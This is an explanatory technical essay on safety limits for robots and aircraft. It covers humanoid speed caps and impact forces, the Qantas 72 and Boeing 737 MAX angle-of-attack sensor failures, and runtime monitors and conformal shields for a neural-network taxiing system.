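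Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, and calls it a safety red line. The newspaper interviewed E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing innovation centre that led drafting of the motion-control part.

Most of the other numbers in the interview are minimum levels of performance. A robot must update its measurements of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. E Lei explains that a robot with slower updates could barely move. It must pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time and be able to walk at 1 m/s or more on flat ground without a load.

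A robot that meets the standard can therefore walk at least twice as fast as the recommended limit near people. To obey the limit, it needs a signal that people are near, and if that signal comes from the robot's own perception, the limit fails when the perception does. A robot that never exceeded 0.5 m/s would avoid this problem, but it would take at least twice as long to cross a warehouse as one walking at 1 m/s.

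### Whether a speed cap is enough

A speed cap doesn't account for the robot's mass, even if it always applies, and E Lei's interview mentions no mass limit. The ISO/TS 15066 contact model gives a rough idea of how much mass matters. Suppose robots of different masses walk into a person's chest at 0.5 m/s. The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm and, if the person is free to move, a mass of 40 kg. It limits the force of a brief contact to 280 N.

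| Robot's mass | Energy at 0.5 m/s (J) | Force, person free to move (N) | Force, person against a wall (N) | Energy of a fall from 0.9 m (J) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 kg | 4 | 330 | 430 | 265 |
| 70 kg | 9 | 400 | 660 | 620 |
| 129 kg (Digit 5) | 16 | 440 | 900 | 1,140 |

The calculation probably overestimates the forces somewhat, because it treats each robot as a single rigid block. Still, all the calculated forces exceed the limit. To keep the force within 280 N if it hit a person with their back to a wall, a robot as heavy as Digit 5 could walk no faster than about 0.16 m/s.

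When the person can move away, a speed cap limits the force of a walking collision. In this model, the force never exceeds 500 N, however heavy the robot is, because the robot can push no harder than it takes to get the person's 40 kg moving. When the person is against a wall, the force has no such limit and grows with the square root of the robot's mass, so a robot four times as heavy hits with twice the force.

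The speed cap makes almost no difference to a fall, because a robot that topples while standing still releases nearly the same energy as one that topples while walking slowly. A designer also cannot apply the cap to every movement, since the robot may need a fast step to avoid falling. The cap would have to cover only the speed at which the robot chooses to walk, so it would not protect a person in the way of a recovery step.

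### Lighter and softer robots

Designers can also reduce the harm through the robot's body, which works without any sensors. For example, when 1X Technologies began taking orders for its household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, it gave the robot's weight as about 30 kg. Neo has a soft covering, and its motors pull on tendons instead of driving heavy gears in the joints.

How hard the robot hits has to be measured, or at least calculated, because it can't be inferred from those features. Suppose a 30 kg robot wears a foam pad 4 cm thick with a stiffness of 5 N/mm. The pad and the chest act as two springs in a row, with a combined stiffness of about 4.2 N/mm. At 0.5 m/s, the pad reduces the force on a person against a wall from 430 N to about 180 N, which is within the limit for a brief contact. The pad compresses by 3.5 cm, so it is barely thick enough. On a robot as heavy as Digit 5, the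 pad would have to compress by more than 7 cm, so it would be squashed flat and the force would rise sharply.

The same pad does little in a fall. It can absorb about 4 joules before it is flat, while a 30 kg robot that has tilted 30 degrees has already gained about 35 joules. Reducing the robot's mass helps more, because the energy of a fall is proportional to mass, but even a 10 kg robot half as tall would release 44 joules in a full fall. A humanoid light enough to fall on people within the limits for robot arms would be too small to be of much use.

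A robot with weak motors would also struggle to do useful work. 1X advertises that Neo can lift about 70 kg, which takes a force of nearly 700 N, so a light robot isn't necessarily weak. A manufacturer could allow high force only for lifting and cap it for other movements, but the robot would have to distinguish lifting a crate from lifting a person's arm.

A wheeled base avoids much of the problem. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. If the base is wide and heavy enough to stand without active balancing, the robot stays upright when its power is cut, and designers can limit its arms much as they would a fixed robot's. But the extra weight makes a collision with the base more dangerous, and the robot can't climb stairs.

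## Two airliner types whose automatic controls trusted a faulty sensor

Automatic protections on airliners, like a humanoid's separate safety controller, help only if their information is right. In 2008 such a protection suddenly pushed down the nose of an Airbus A330 in level flight, injuring more than a hundred people. In 2018 and 2019 another automatic function contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. In all three cases the software, which engineers had written without machine learning, acted on a false value for the angle of attack.

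The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the air stops following the wing's upper surface and lift drops sharply. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose. Small vanes on the sides of the fuselage turn with the airflow to measure the angle. If the measurement is falsely high, software that guards against stalls will lower the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally.

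### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the upset that followed to one of three units that supply flight data to the aircraft's control computers. The unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it was labelling one quantity's value as another. The Australian investigators never established what triggered this.

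The computers had two good units to compare with the bad one, so the spikes should have done no harm. The ATSB describes how the computers filtered the three angle-of-attack readings:

1. Normally, they used the average of readings 1 and 2.
2. If either of these differed too much from the middle value of the three, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
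4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they averaged the current readings 1 and 2 without first checking them against the third.

Each spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit. One spike started the 1.2-second wait, and another was present when the wait ended. The computers then averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a correct 2.3 degrees and got about 26 degrees. They would have switched off the stall protection for any value above 30 degrees, so the averaging turned an implausible reading into one they accepted. A limit on how fast the value could change made things worse, because it did not apply to the jump but slowed the return to the correct value.

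Two functions responded by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail that raise and lower the nose. The stall protection contributed 4 degrees of movement, and a function that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack contributed 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds.

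The drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 people needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened. People without a fastened belt were injured at a much higher rate, and a belt works regardless of what the flight computers have calculated.

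Having several computers did not help either. After the first drop, the aircraft's self-monitoring removed the first computer from elevator control, and others took over. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, because the replacements used the same algorithm and the same false readings.

### How the filter came to have this flaw

Airbus added the 1.2-second wait when it redesigned the filter after a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991. On that flight, readings 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time. Their vanes sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and the computers rejected the correct reading from the left.

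In its safety assessment, Airbus had identified the danger of a nose-down command that the pilots could not counteract. It found only one possible cause, two units sending wrong data at once, and estimated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways it could fail.

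Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate was within the regulatory limit for a "hazardous" failure, the level below "catastrophic".

Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* says Airbus later changed the software to remove the 1.2-second wait, add checks on whether the three readings agree, and reject a unit whose readings oscillate. These changes all improve sensing, and none of the changes listed reduces how far the two functions can move the elevators.

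### What limited the harm on the A330

Existing restrictions on the two functions would have made the same spikes less dangerous near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds. The computers reject a faulty unit after one second, so spikes from a single unit can't trigger the protection at that height. The other function, which contributed 6 degrees, works only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. Airbus simulated a false stall-protection command just above 500 feet, and the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

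The second drop on Flight 72 gives a rough idea of what happens when an automatic function has less authority, meaning it can't move a control as far. By then the computers had switched to a mode without stall protection, which left only the other function's 6 degrees of authority. The nose dropped to 3.5 degrees below level, compared with 8.4 in the first drop, and the aircraft lost 400 feet instead of 690, even though the false command lasted longer, about 2.8 seconds. The pattern of spikes was different, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is what one would expect if authority determines how much harm a false reading can do.

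### What MCAS was for

The Boeing 737 MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines, mounted higher and further forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that the new engines made the control column feel too light in some rare conditions, such as close to a stall. Regulations require the column to be harder to pull in those conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

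MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that carries the elevators. When the angle of attack was high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep it up. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, gives another reason for the system, which is that it made the aircraft handle so much like earlier 737s that pilots did not need simulator training to switch.

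The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It started with the left one after power-up and alternated from flight to flight.

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. Flight tests showed that this was too little at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed. The stabiliser can turn only 4.2 degrees nose-down from its neutral position. Reaching the stop from there would have taken seven uncorrected activations of the original version, but only two of the new one at low speed.

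Both limits applied to a single activation. Pilots can move the stabiliser with an electric trim switch on the control wheel, and each use of the switch reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from its current position. Limiting each action does not limit their combined effect, which is also a problem for insulin pumps.

Boeing also had to weaken an older safeguard. On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops the electric motor from turning the stabiliser nose-down. That safeguard depends only on which way the pilot is moving the column. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

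### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Before Lion Air Flight 610, mechanics had replaced the left sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. On the plane's previous flight, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began. They landed safely.

The crew on 29 October 2018 did not find this solution. The captain kept control for a while by repeatedly trimming the nose back up, then handed over to the first officer. The next activation moved the stabiliser 2 degrees in eight seconds, and the first officer's trim input reversed only 0.2 degrees of that. After further activations, a pull of 103 pounds (about 460 newtons) on the column could not stop the descent. The regulations allow for a brief two-handed pull of at most 75 pounds. All 189 people on board died.

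In November 2018, as a first remedy, the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved on its own, while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA's review, published in November 2020 before Ethiopian investigators had finished their work, attributes the MCAS activation in both accidents to false data from a single sensor.

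### Why the hazard assessment missed the combined effect

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This rating allowed the failure to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. It did not require Boeing to trace the possible causes and their effects in detail, or to use a second sensor. AINonline (2020), reporting on a US inspector general's review, also links the single-sensor design to Boeing's judgement that the risk was not catastrophic.

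The rating came largely from simulator tests in which Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and pilots recovered using the column alone. But the tests did not include a false sensor reading. On Lion Air 610, the false reading activated MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and caused airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to respond to these warnings while the stabiliser was moving, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

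KNKT is inconsistent about whether anyone tested the full 2.5 degrees. In one place it describes a Boeing simulator evaluation at low speed that rated the effect as minor, but in its analysis it concludes that the simulations only went up to 0.6 degrees. Nobody simulated repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed them and decided they were no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each movement before the next.

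Boeing also followed FAA guidance that pilots respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. In that time MCAS moves the stabiliser by only 0.81 degrees. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, but he used the trim switch only after 10 seconds the first time and 8 seconds the second, so the stabiliser moved much further than 0.81 degrees both times.

Another reason was incomplete paperwork. Boeing told FAA test pilots about the higher limit and updated one system description but not the safety assessment for the stabiliser, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

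The sensor rarely failed. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly due to sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or roughly one in ten million hours. This is about the maximum rate allowed for a failure classed as "hazardous". KNKT estimates one sensor failure in a million hours for the 737 MAX, but based on a single failure in a small fleet. Even at the lower rate, an aircraft type as common as the 737 will have such a failure every year or two, so it matters what the software can do when one happens.

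### The redesign

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made Boeing's changes mandatory. Three of them address false activation of MCAS.

The computers compare the readings from two sensors and switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. They also switch off Speed Trim, a related function that moves the stabiliser to help hold the aircraft's speed. The 21-degree error on Lion Air 610 would have triggered this check. The check resembles some of the monitors that engineers put around learned controllers. The threshold can't be much lower because the two sensors often differ slightly in normal flight, so the check would miss an error of 5 degrees. It would also miss a large error that affected both sensors equally.

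However, if the electronics detect a broken circuit in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other alone. A false reading from the remaining sensor could then activate MCAS. The FAA considers this acceptable because a second independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable.

**MCAS can now activate only once per event.** The trim switch no longer resets it. After one activation, the measured angle has to fall well below the threshold and rise above it again before MCAS can activate again. A reading stuck too high, as on Lion Air 610, can therefore cause only one movement of up to 2.5 degrees. But the sensor reading still determines what counts as a new event, so a false reading that swung up and down could cause several activations, although MCAS normally reverses its own movement each time the reading falls.

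The computers compare the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, they switch off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the limit so that pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the control column alone, without using the trim switch or cutting power to the stabiliser motor.

The table shows what would happen if both sensors gave the same falsely high reading. It includes a fourth change, in which the aircraft's two flight computers check each other's stabiliser commands.

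| Change | Information it uses | Result if both sensors read equally high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of two sensors | Both angle-of-attack readings | The check finds no disagreement, so MCAS activates |
| One activation per event | Whether the measured angle has fallen and risen again | One movement of up to 2.5 degrees, or more than one if the readings swing |
| Limit on total movement | Position of the stabiliser | MCAS stops while the column can still counter it |
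| Cross-check between computers | Stabiliser commands calculated by both computers from the same data | Both computers calculate the same wrong command, so the check finds no fault |

Comparing the sensors improves perception by making the software less likely to act on a false angle. The cross-check catches computer faults but not bad data. Allowing only one activation per event reduces the software's authority, but this limit depends partly on the same readings that may be false. Only the limit on total movement would hold if the software were completely wrong about the angle of attack.

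That limit holds only if the stabiliser's position sensor works and a pilot pulls on the column. The starting position for the comparison resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight with the measured angle below the threshold. In principle, a false reading that came and went over many minutes could therefore start a new count, though the pilots would have time to trim the aircraft in between.

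Because of the other changes, the FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach the limit. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* notes that Boeing had to change little to make a false activation harmless.

### What less authority costs

Reducing a protection's authority can also make flying more dangerous, because aircraft do come close to stalling. The ATSB's *Stall warnings in high-capacity aircraft* identifies 33 serious or higher-risk incidents with a stall warning in Australia between 2008 and 2012. Most involved brief warnings in turbulence during the approach to land. The count does not show how many accidents automatic protections prevented.

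Limiting MCAS seems to have little downside. Its job was to make the column feel heavier, and Boeing and the FAA confirmed in tests that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall meets the rules with or without it. The redesign leaves the maximum for one activation at 2.5 degrees. Going back to 0.6 degrees would have made a false activation milder, but flight tests had shown that this was too little at low speed. Boeing instead capped the total, which keeps the movement MCAS needs in a genuine event and prevents false activations from adding up.

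A tighter cap would have a bigger drawback on the A330. If the stall protection could have moved the elevators by only 1 or 2 degrees, the drop on Flight 72 would probably have injured fewer people, but the protection might have been too weak to stop a real stall. Similarly, the two-second delay near the ground blocks false commands from a single faulty unit, but it also delays help in a real stall, when the pilots have the least room to recover.

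Airbus's decision to improve the sensing and leave the automatic controls' authority unchanged is reasonable. In more than 28 million flight hours, the flaw had caused one accident and no deaths, and each false command had ended within three seconds. The same decision would have been much harder to justify on the 737 MAX, where MCAS could keep adding nose-down movement until the pilots could no longer hold the aircraft level.

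## An aircraft that taxis by camera: runtime monitors and their own errors

Engineers want to use monitors like the sensor comparison in the redesigned MCAS with learned controllers, because checking each action at runtime is easier than proving that a neural network will always choose a good one. But a monitor relies on an estimate of the machine's state, and that estimate can also be wrong.

Researchers have studied this problem on TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway. A camera on the right wing takes pictures of the ground ahead. The network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional, hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer.

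### How TaxiNet loses the centreline

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of TaxiNet in about 4,000 flight simulator runs. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of it and stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs and gave the controller the true position and heading, the aircraft succeeded every time, so all the failures came from perception.

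The network did badly in early-morning light and where another runway crossed the markings. On sunny afternoons, the aircraft's shadow moved across the image and caused errors. Retraining on more varied images reduced runway departures to 0.6%, but the network still did badly at the intersection. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the camera's position on the right wing also caused errors. The camera sees more of the runway from one side of the centreline than from the other, and the resulting errors steered a simulated aircraft off the runway.

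*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. On average, the network misjudged the distance from the centreline by 1.2 m and the heading by 7.9 degrees. The paper also divided the distances into five bands and the headings into three, and the network chose the right band for 62% of distances and 70% of headings. It did worst near the edges, where mistakes matter most. When the aircraft was far to the left, the network recognised this in only 25% of images and placed the aircraft on the centreline in 38%. This may be because its training images mostly showed an aircraft following the line.

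A newer network would probably do better, but errors of this kind are what a monitor has to catch.

### Switching to a trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998, combines an untrusted controller, a simple fallback controller, and a switch. The untrusted controller drives while the aircraft is well away from danger. When the aircraft gets too close, the switch hands control to the fallback, which might brake to a stop. Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switch, which can both be small conventional programs.

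*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this approach, which aerospace engineers call runtime assurance, as the most likely near-term way to certify neural networks that control aircraft. The approach does not require a learned system. In automatic ground-collision avoidance, for example, the untrusted controller is a human pilot, and conventional software intervenes if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

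The switch has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, at 20 degrees to the centreline, and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 12.5 m to stop and moves 4.3 m sideways in that distance. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft may drift another 1.7 m before it starts to brake. Păsăreanu and colleagues put the edge of the safe area 8 m from the centreline, so the switch has to act by the time the aircraft is 2 m out. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes the common error of treating every safe position as one from which the fallback can recover. An aircraft 6 m out is still on the taxiway, but at this heading and speed it can't stop before leaving it.

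Switching earlier leaves more margin but causes more unnecessary stops. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this trade-off as the main problem in designing the switch. The accuracy of the position estimate matters at least as much. If the monitor's estimate of the distance from the centreline is 2 m too low, the switch acts when the aircraft is 4 m out, and the aircraft stops 10 m out.

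### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield checks individual actions. Engineers calculate in advance which actions are acceptable in each state, and the shield blocks all others. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for a simplified taxiing problem with 15 states (five distance bands times three headings) and three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right. For each state and command, a program calculates the probability of failure over the next few steps if the aircraft carries out the command and then steers as well as possible. The shield allows the command if this probability is at most a threshold λ.

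They prove that if perception is perfect, and the aircraft never reaches a state in which the shield blocks every command, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

At λ = 0.1, the strictest limit tested, the upper bound on the risk over 30 steps is 96%, which is almost no assurance. The actual risk may be far lower, but a useful guarantee for a long trip needs a much smaller λ.

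Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when state x is safe and zero at the boundary. On the taxiway, h could be the distance to the edge. The filter allows an action u only if

dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and k is a positive constant. In words, the aircraft may approach the edge only at a speed proportional to the distance that remains. The distance then shrinks no faster than h(0)e^(−kt), which never reaches zero. The filter usually projects a forbidden request onto the nearest permitted action.

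Suppose that k = 0.25 per second and, for simplicity, that the controller sets the sideways speed directly. An aircraft 1 m from the centreline is 7 m from the edge and may drift outwards at up to 1.75 m/s. At 7 m from the centreline, it may drift outwards at only 0.25 m/s. If the camera places an aircraft at 1 m when it is really at 7 m, the filter permits 1.75 m/s, and the aircraft can cross the edge in just over half a second.

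All three methods need the state. The switch compares it with a trigger, the shield looks it up in a table, and the barrier condition contains it as x. The SARA shield for robot arms also needs the state.

### A set of possible states

The conformal shield, which Scarbro and colleagues published in June 2025, does not rely on a single estimate. It uses conformal prediction, the method that set the size of the spheres around people's joints, to turn the network's output into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a network that chooses between a few states, the standard form works like this:

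1. Engineers collect calibration images for which they know the true state and which they did not use in training.
2. For each image, they record the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
3. They choose a threshold that most of these values exceed. For 95% coverage, about 5% may fall below it.
4. In operation, the system keeps every state whose probability reaches the threshold.

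Suppose glare spoils a picture. The network gives the centre a probability of 60%, the left 30%, the far left 8% and the right 2%. If the threshold is 5%, the set contains the centre, the left and the far left.

The shield then allows a command only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, a left turn would be fine from the centre but would take it off the taxiway from the far left. The shield therefore blocks the left turn, even though the network's output indicates that the aircraft is probably in the centre.

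The number of calibration images limits the guarantee. With n images, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it returns every possible state. Scarbro and colleagues set aside 825 of their 5,500 images (15%) for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was about 0.12%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% would take at least 999 calibration images, and guaranteeing one in a million would take about a million.

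### Results on the simulated taxiway

Scarbro and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft. They placed it at random on a taxiway and trained a network on its camera images. They then measured how often the network produced each set of states and used a program called a model checker to calculate what would happen over trips of up to 30 steps. They did not drive the robot with the shield switched on. In their model, the aircraft fails to follow a command 10% of the time, for example because of wind.

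A trip could succeed, fail, or leave the aircraft stuck because no command was acceptable in every state in the set. The researchers compared the conformal shield with an ordinary one that used only the network's best estimate.

The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure. With 95% coverage, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more trips than with the ordinary shield. With 99% and 99.5% coverage, the sets became so large that the aircraft was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer trips than with the ordinary shield. Failures fell at these two settings partly because a stuck aircraft can't leave the taxiway.

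A real aircraft that got stuck would have to stop, take another picture or call a person, and the study does not specify which. Whether the higher settings are safer overall depends on how safe that response is.

### How a 0.1% error adds up

Coverage applies to one image at a time, but a trip has many. If the set misses the true state with probability 0.1% at each step, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in 100 steps is

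1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Without independence, the probability of at least one miss in 100 steps is still at most 100 × 0.1%, or 10%. In the simulated tests of *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and took one picture a second, so it would travel only 500 m in 100 steps. With 99.5% coverage, the highest that Scarbro and colleagues tested, the probability of a miss over that distance would be 39% if misses were independent.

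A miss is harmful only if the shield allows a command that is dangerous in the true state and the controller chooses it. An error that lasts one second also does limited damage, since an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course at 5 m/s moves 0.9 m sideways in that time.

Independence is a poor assumption for a camera, however, because a shadow or a patch of glare stays in view. Suppose misses come in runs of 20 steps. The average number of misses is the same, but now only about 0.5% of trips contain any. Those trips are much more dangerous, because in 20 seconds the aircraft could move 17 m sideways, far beyond the edge. The model checker's calculations leave out this clustering because they treat the error at each step as independent.

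The chances of error also add up across quantities. If a system calculates a 95% range for distance and a separate 95% range for heading, the chance that both are right is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

### Fog that the calibration images did not contain

If engineers collected the calibration images in clear weather, the conformal guarantee does not apply in fog. The network may assign high probabilities to wrong states, and a threshold set on clear images may then exclude the true state. The nominal coverage is still 99.9%, but the real coverage is unknown. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists markings that are obscured or not visible among the initiating causes of a runway departure in a similar taxiing system, so such conditions are foreseeable.

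Adding some foggy images doesn't fully solve the problem, because the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 1% of images are foggy, a system that is right every time in clear weather but only 90% of the time in fog still reaches 99.9% coverage overall. An aircraft that taxis through fog for 100 steps would have about ten misses on average. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog, but the system then has to detect when it is foggy.

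Scarbro and colleagues also point out that a shielded aircraft visits different positions from the randomly moving aircraft that produced their calibration images. They therefore leave even the single-step guarantee to future work. They suggest collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but have not tested whether this works.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

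A set of possible states can also correct a controller's input. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, from September 2026, describes a system in which a second network takes the perception network's output and produces a set of states that could have caused it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of those states were the true one. If the car ahead might be anywhere from 15 to 25 m away, the controller brakes as if it were 15 m away.

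The simulated driving tests covered three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for a total of 54 combinations. When the controllers were given the car's true state, the car was safe in all 54. When they used learned perception, it was safe in all nine combinations with clear skies and in none of the 45 with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened those trips by only 2.8% on average.

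In each of the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, even though the training data covered 20 kinds of weather. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another controller was safe on the same roads in the same weather, so the safety of the correction depended partly on which controller it was correcting.

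Choosing the riskiest state works only if an action that is safe there is also safe in every less risky state. That assumption is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough to stop within 15 m will also stop within 25 m. It is doubtful for steering, because an aircraft near the left edge and one near the right edge are equally at risk but need opposite corrections. A shield that checks every state in the set does not have this problem.

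### Guarantees that hold for any policy

Companies often retrain learned policies and would rather not repeat the safety analysis each time. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which a monitor's guarantee holds regardless of which policy proposes the actions.

Testing proposals one at a time is not enough, because a policy may keep trying until the monitor accepts a dangerous one. If the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of accepting at least one in ten tries and a 92% chance in 50. The policy doesn't have to be malicious, since many planners try again after a rejection.

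The remedy is to calculate the whole set of allowed actions before looking at any proposal. If this set contains nothing dangerous, the number of attempts makes no difference. When the calculation itself is exact, the probability of a safety violation during a trip is at most

Γ + η.

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated set, and η is the risk left over from the design, such as a fallback that fails. The policy does not appear in the formula, so a bad policy can't raise the bound, though it will trigger the fallback constantly.

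This holds only if every command from the policy is checked before it reaches the controls, even when the policy reports high confidence. Γ must also hold whatever the policy does, and Wan and colleagues note that conformal sets calibrated on one controller's behaviour do not ensure this. A new taxiing policy could take the aircraft to places where the camera's pictures look different, so engineers would probably have to recalibrate the conformal shield after replacing the policy.

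### When a monitor cannot decide

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Suppose that fog hides the markings, and the aircraft is either 1 m from the centreline, where going straight is fine, or 7 m from it and pointing outwards, where going straight is dangerous. Let α be the probability that the monitor allows something dangerous in the bad position, and β the probability that it refuses to go straight in the good one. Let δ measure how well the observations distinguish the two positions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

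α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the pictures look the same in both positions, δ is 0, and a monitor that makes the dangerous mistake at most 1% of the time must also refuse at least 99% of the time in the good position. If δ is 0.9, it must still refuse at least 9% of the time there. No algorithm can do better, because the observations don't contain enough information to always tell the two positions apart.

Al-Eryani (October 2026) studied monitors whose measurements an attacker has corrupted, in a mobile phone network where a learned program balances the load between cells. Suppose the attacker controls up to q measurements, there is no noise, and the monitor must not interrupt the program while the network is well within its limits. The monitor can guarantee safety only if it could still work out the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2q of its measurements.

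The factor of two is easiest to explain with identical sensors. With three sensors, a monitor can identify a single faulty one because the other two agree, but with only two it can detect a disagreement without being able to tell which sensor is wrong. The redesigned MCAS therefore switches off when its two sensors disagree.

A monitor without enough good measurements can still be safe if it acts on the worst state that fits the data. Al-Eryani simulated an attack on a network in which a load of 1 counted as unsafe. A monitor that used a single plausible state, which the attacker chose, never stepped in, and the load reached 52.9. A monitor that checked every plausible state switched to the fallback at step 13 and kept the load to 0.58. The network stayed safe but was less useful, because the attacker could still force the switch at will.

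Accidental errors, unlike attacks, are not planned, so this condition is stricter than they usually require. But fog can corrupt several cameras in the same way at once, and a monitor that assumes only one sensor is faulty at a time would not protect against that either.

### Fixed caps as the limiting case

Fixed caps and shields may look like different kinds of safeguard, but a fixed cap is what remains of a shield when the monitor knows nothing about its surroundings. Let A(s) be the set of actions that are safe in state s. If the monitor knows only that the true state is somewhere in a set C, it can allow the actions that are safe in all of C:

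A(C) = ⋂ A(s), taken over every s in C.

Adding a state to C can remove actions from A(C) but never add any. As perception gets worse, C grows and fewer actions remain. In the worst case, C contains every possible state, and A(C) contains only the actions that are safe in all of them. These actions don't depend on what the camera shows, so engineers can calculate them once and build them in as a fixed limit. When C contains every state, it must contain the true one, so Γ is zero and only the design risk η remains.

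The table applies this to Scarbro and colleagues' taxiing model. It removes commands that cause failure at the next step and ignores the 10% of cases where the aircraft does not follow the command.

| States the monitor cannot rule out | Commands that remain |
| --- | --- |
| Centre, pointing straight | Left, straight, right |
| Centre, left or far left, pointing straight | Straight, right |
| Centre, pointing left or right | Straight |
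| Far left pointing left, or far right pointing right | None |
| All 15 states | None |

No single steering command is safe in every state, because at least two states each need a correction that would be disastrous in the other. A fixed limit on steering therefore can't make this aircraft safe.

A robot arm's speed is different, because going slower reduces the force of an impact whatever the arm hits. In the contact model for robot arms, the 12 kg arm may move at up to 1.35 m/s if it could hit a free hand, 0.30 m/s if it could trap one, and just under 0.07 m/s if it could hit a face that can't recoil. If all three are possible, the lowest limit applies, so the arm can still move, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. In general, a fixed cap still allows a useful action when doing less is at least as safe in every state and the amount that is safe in the worst state is enough for the job.

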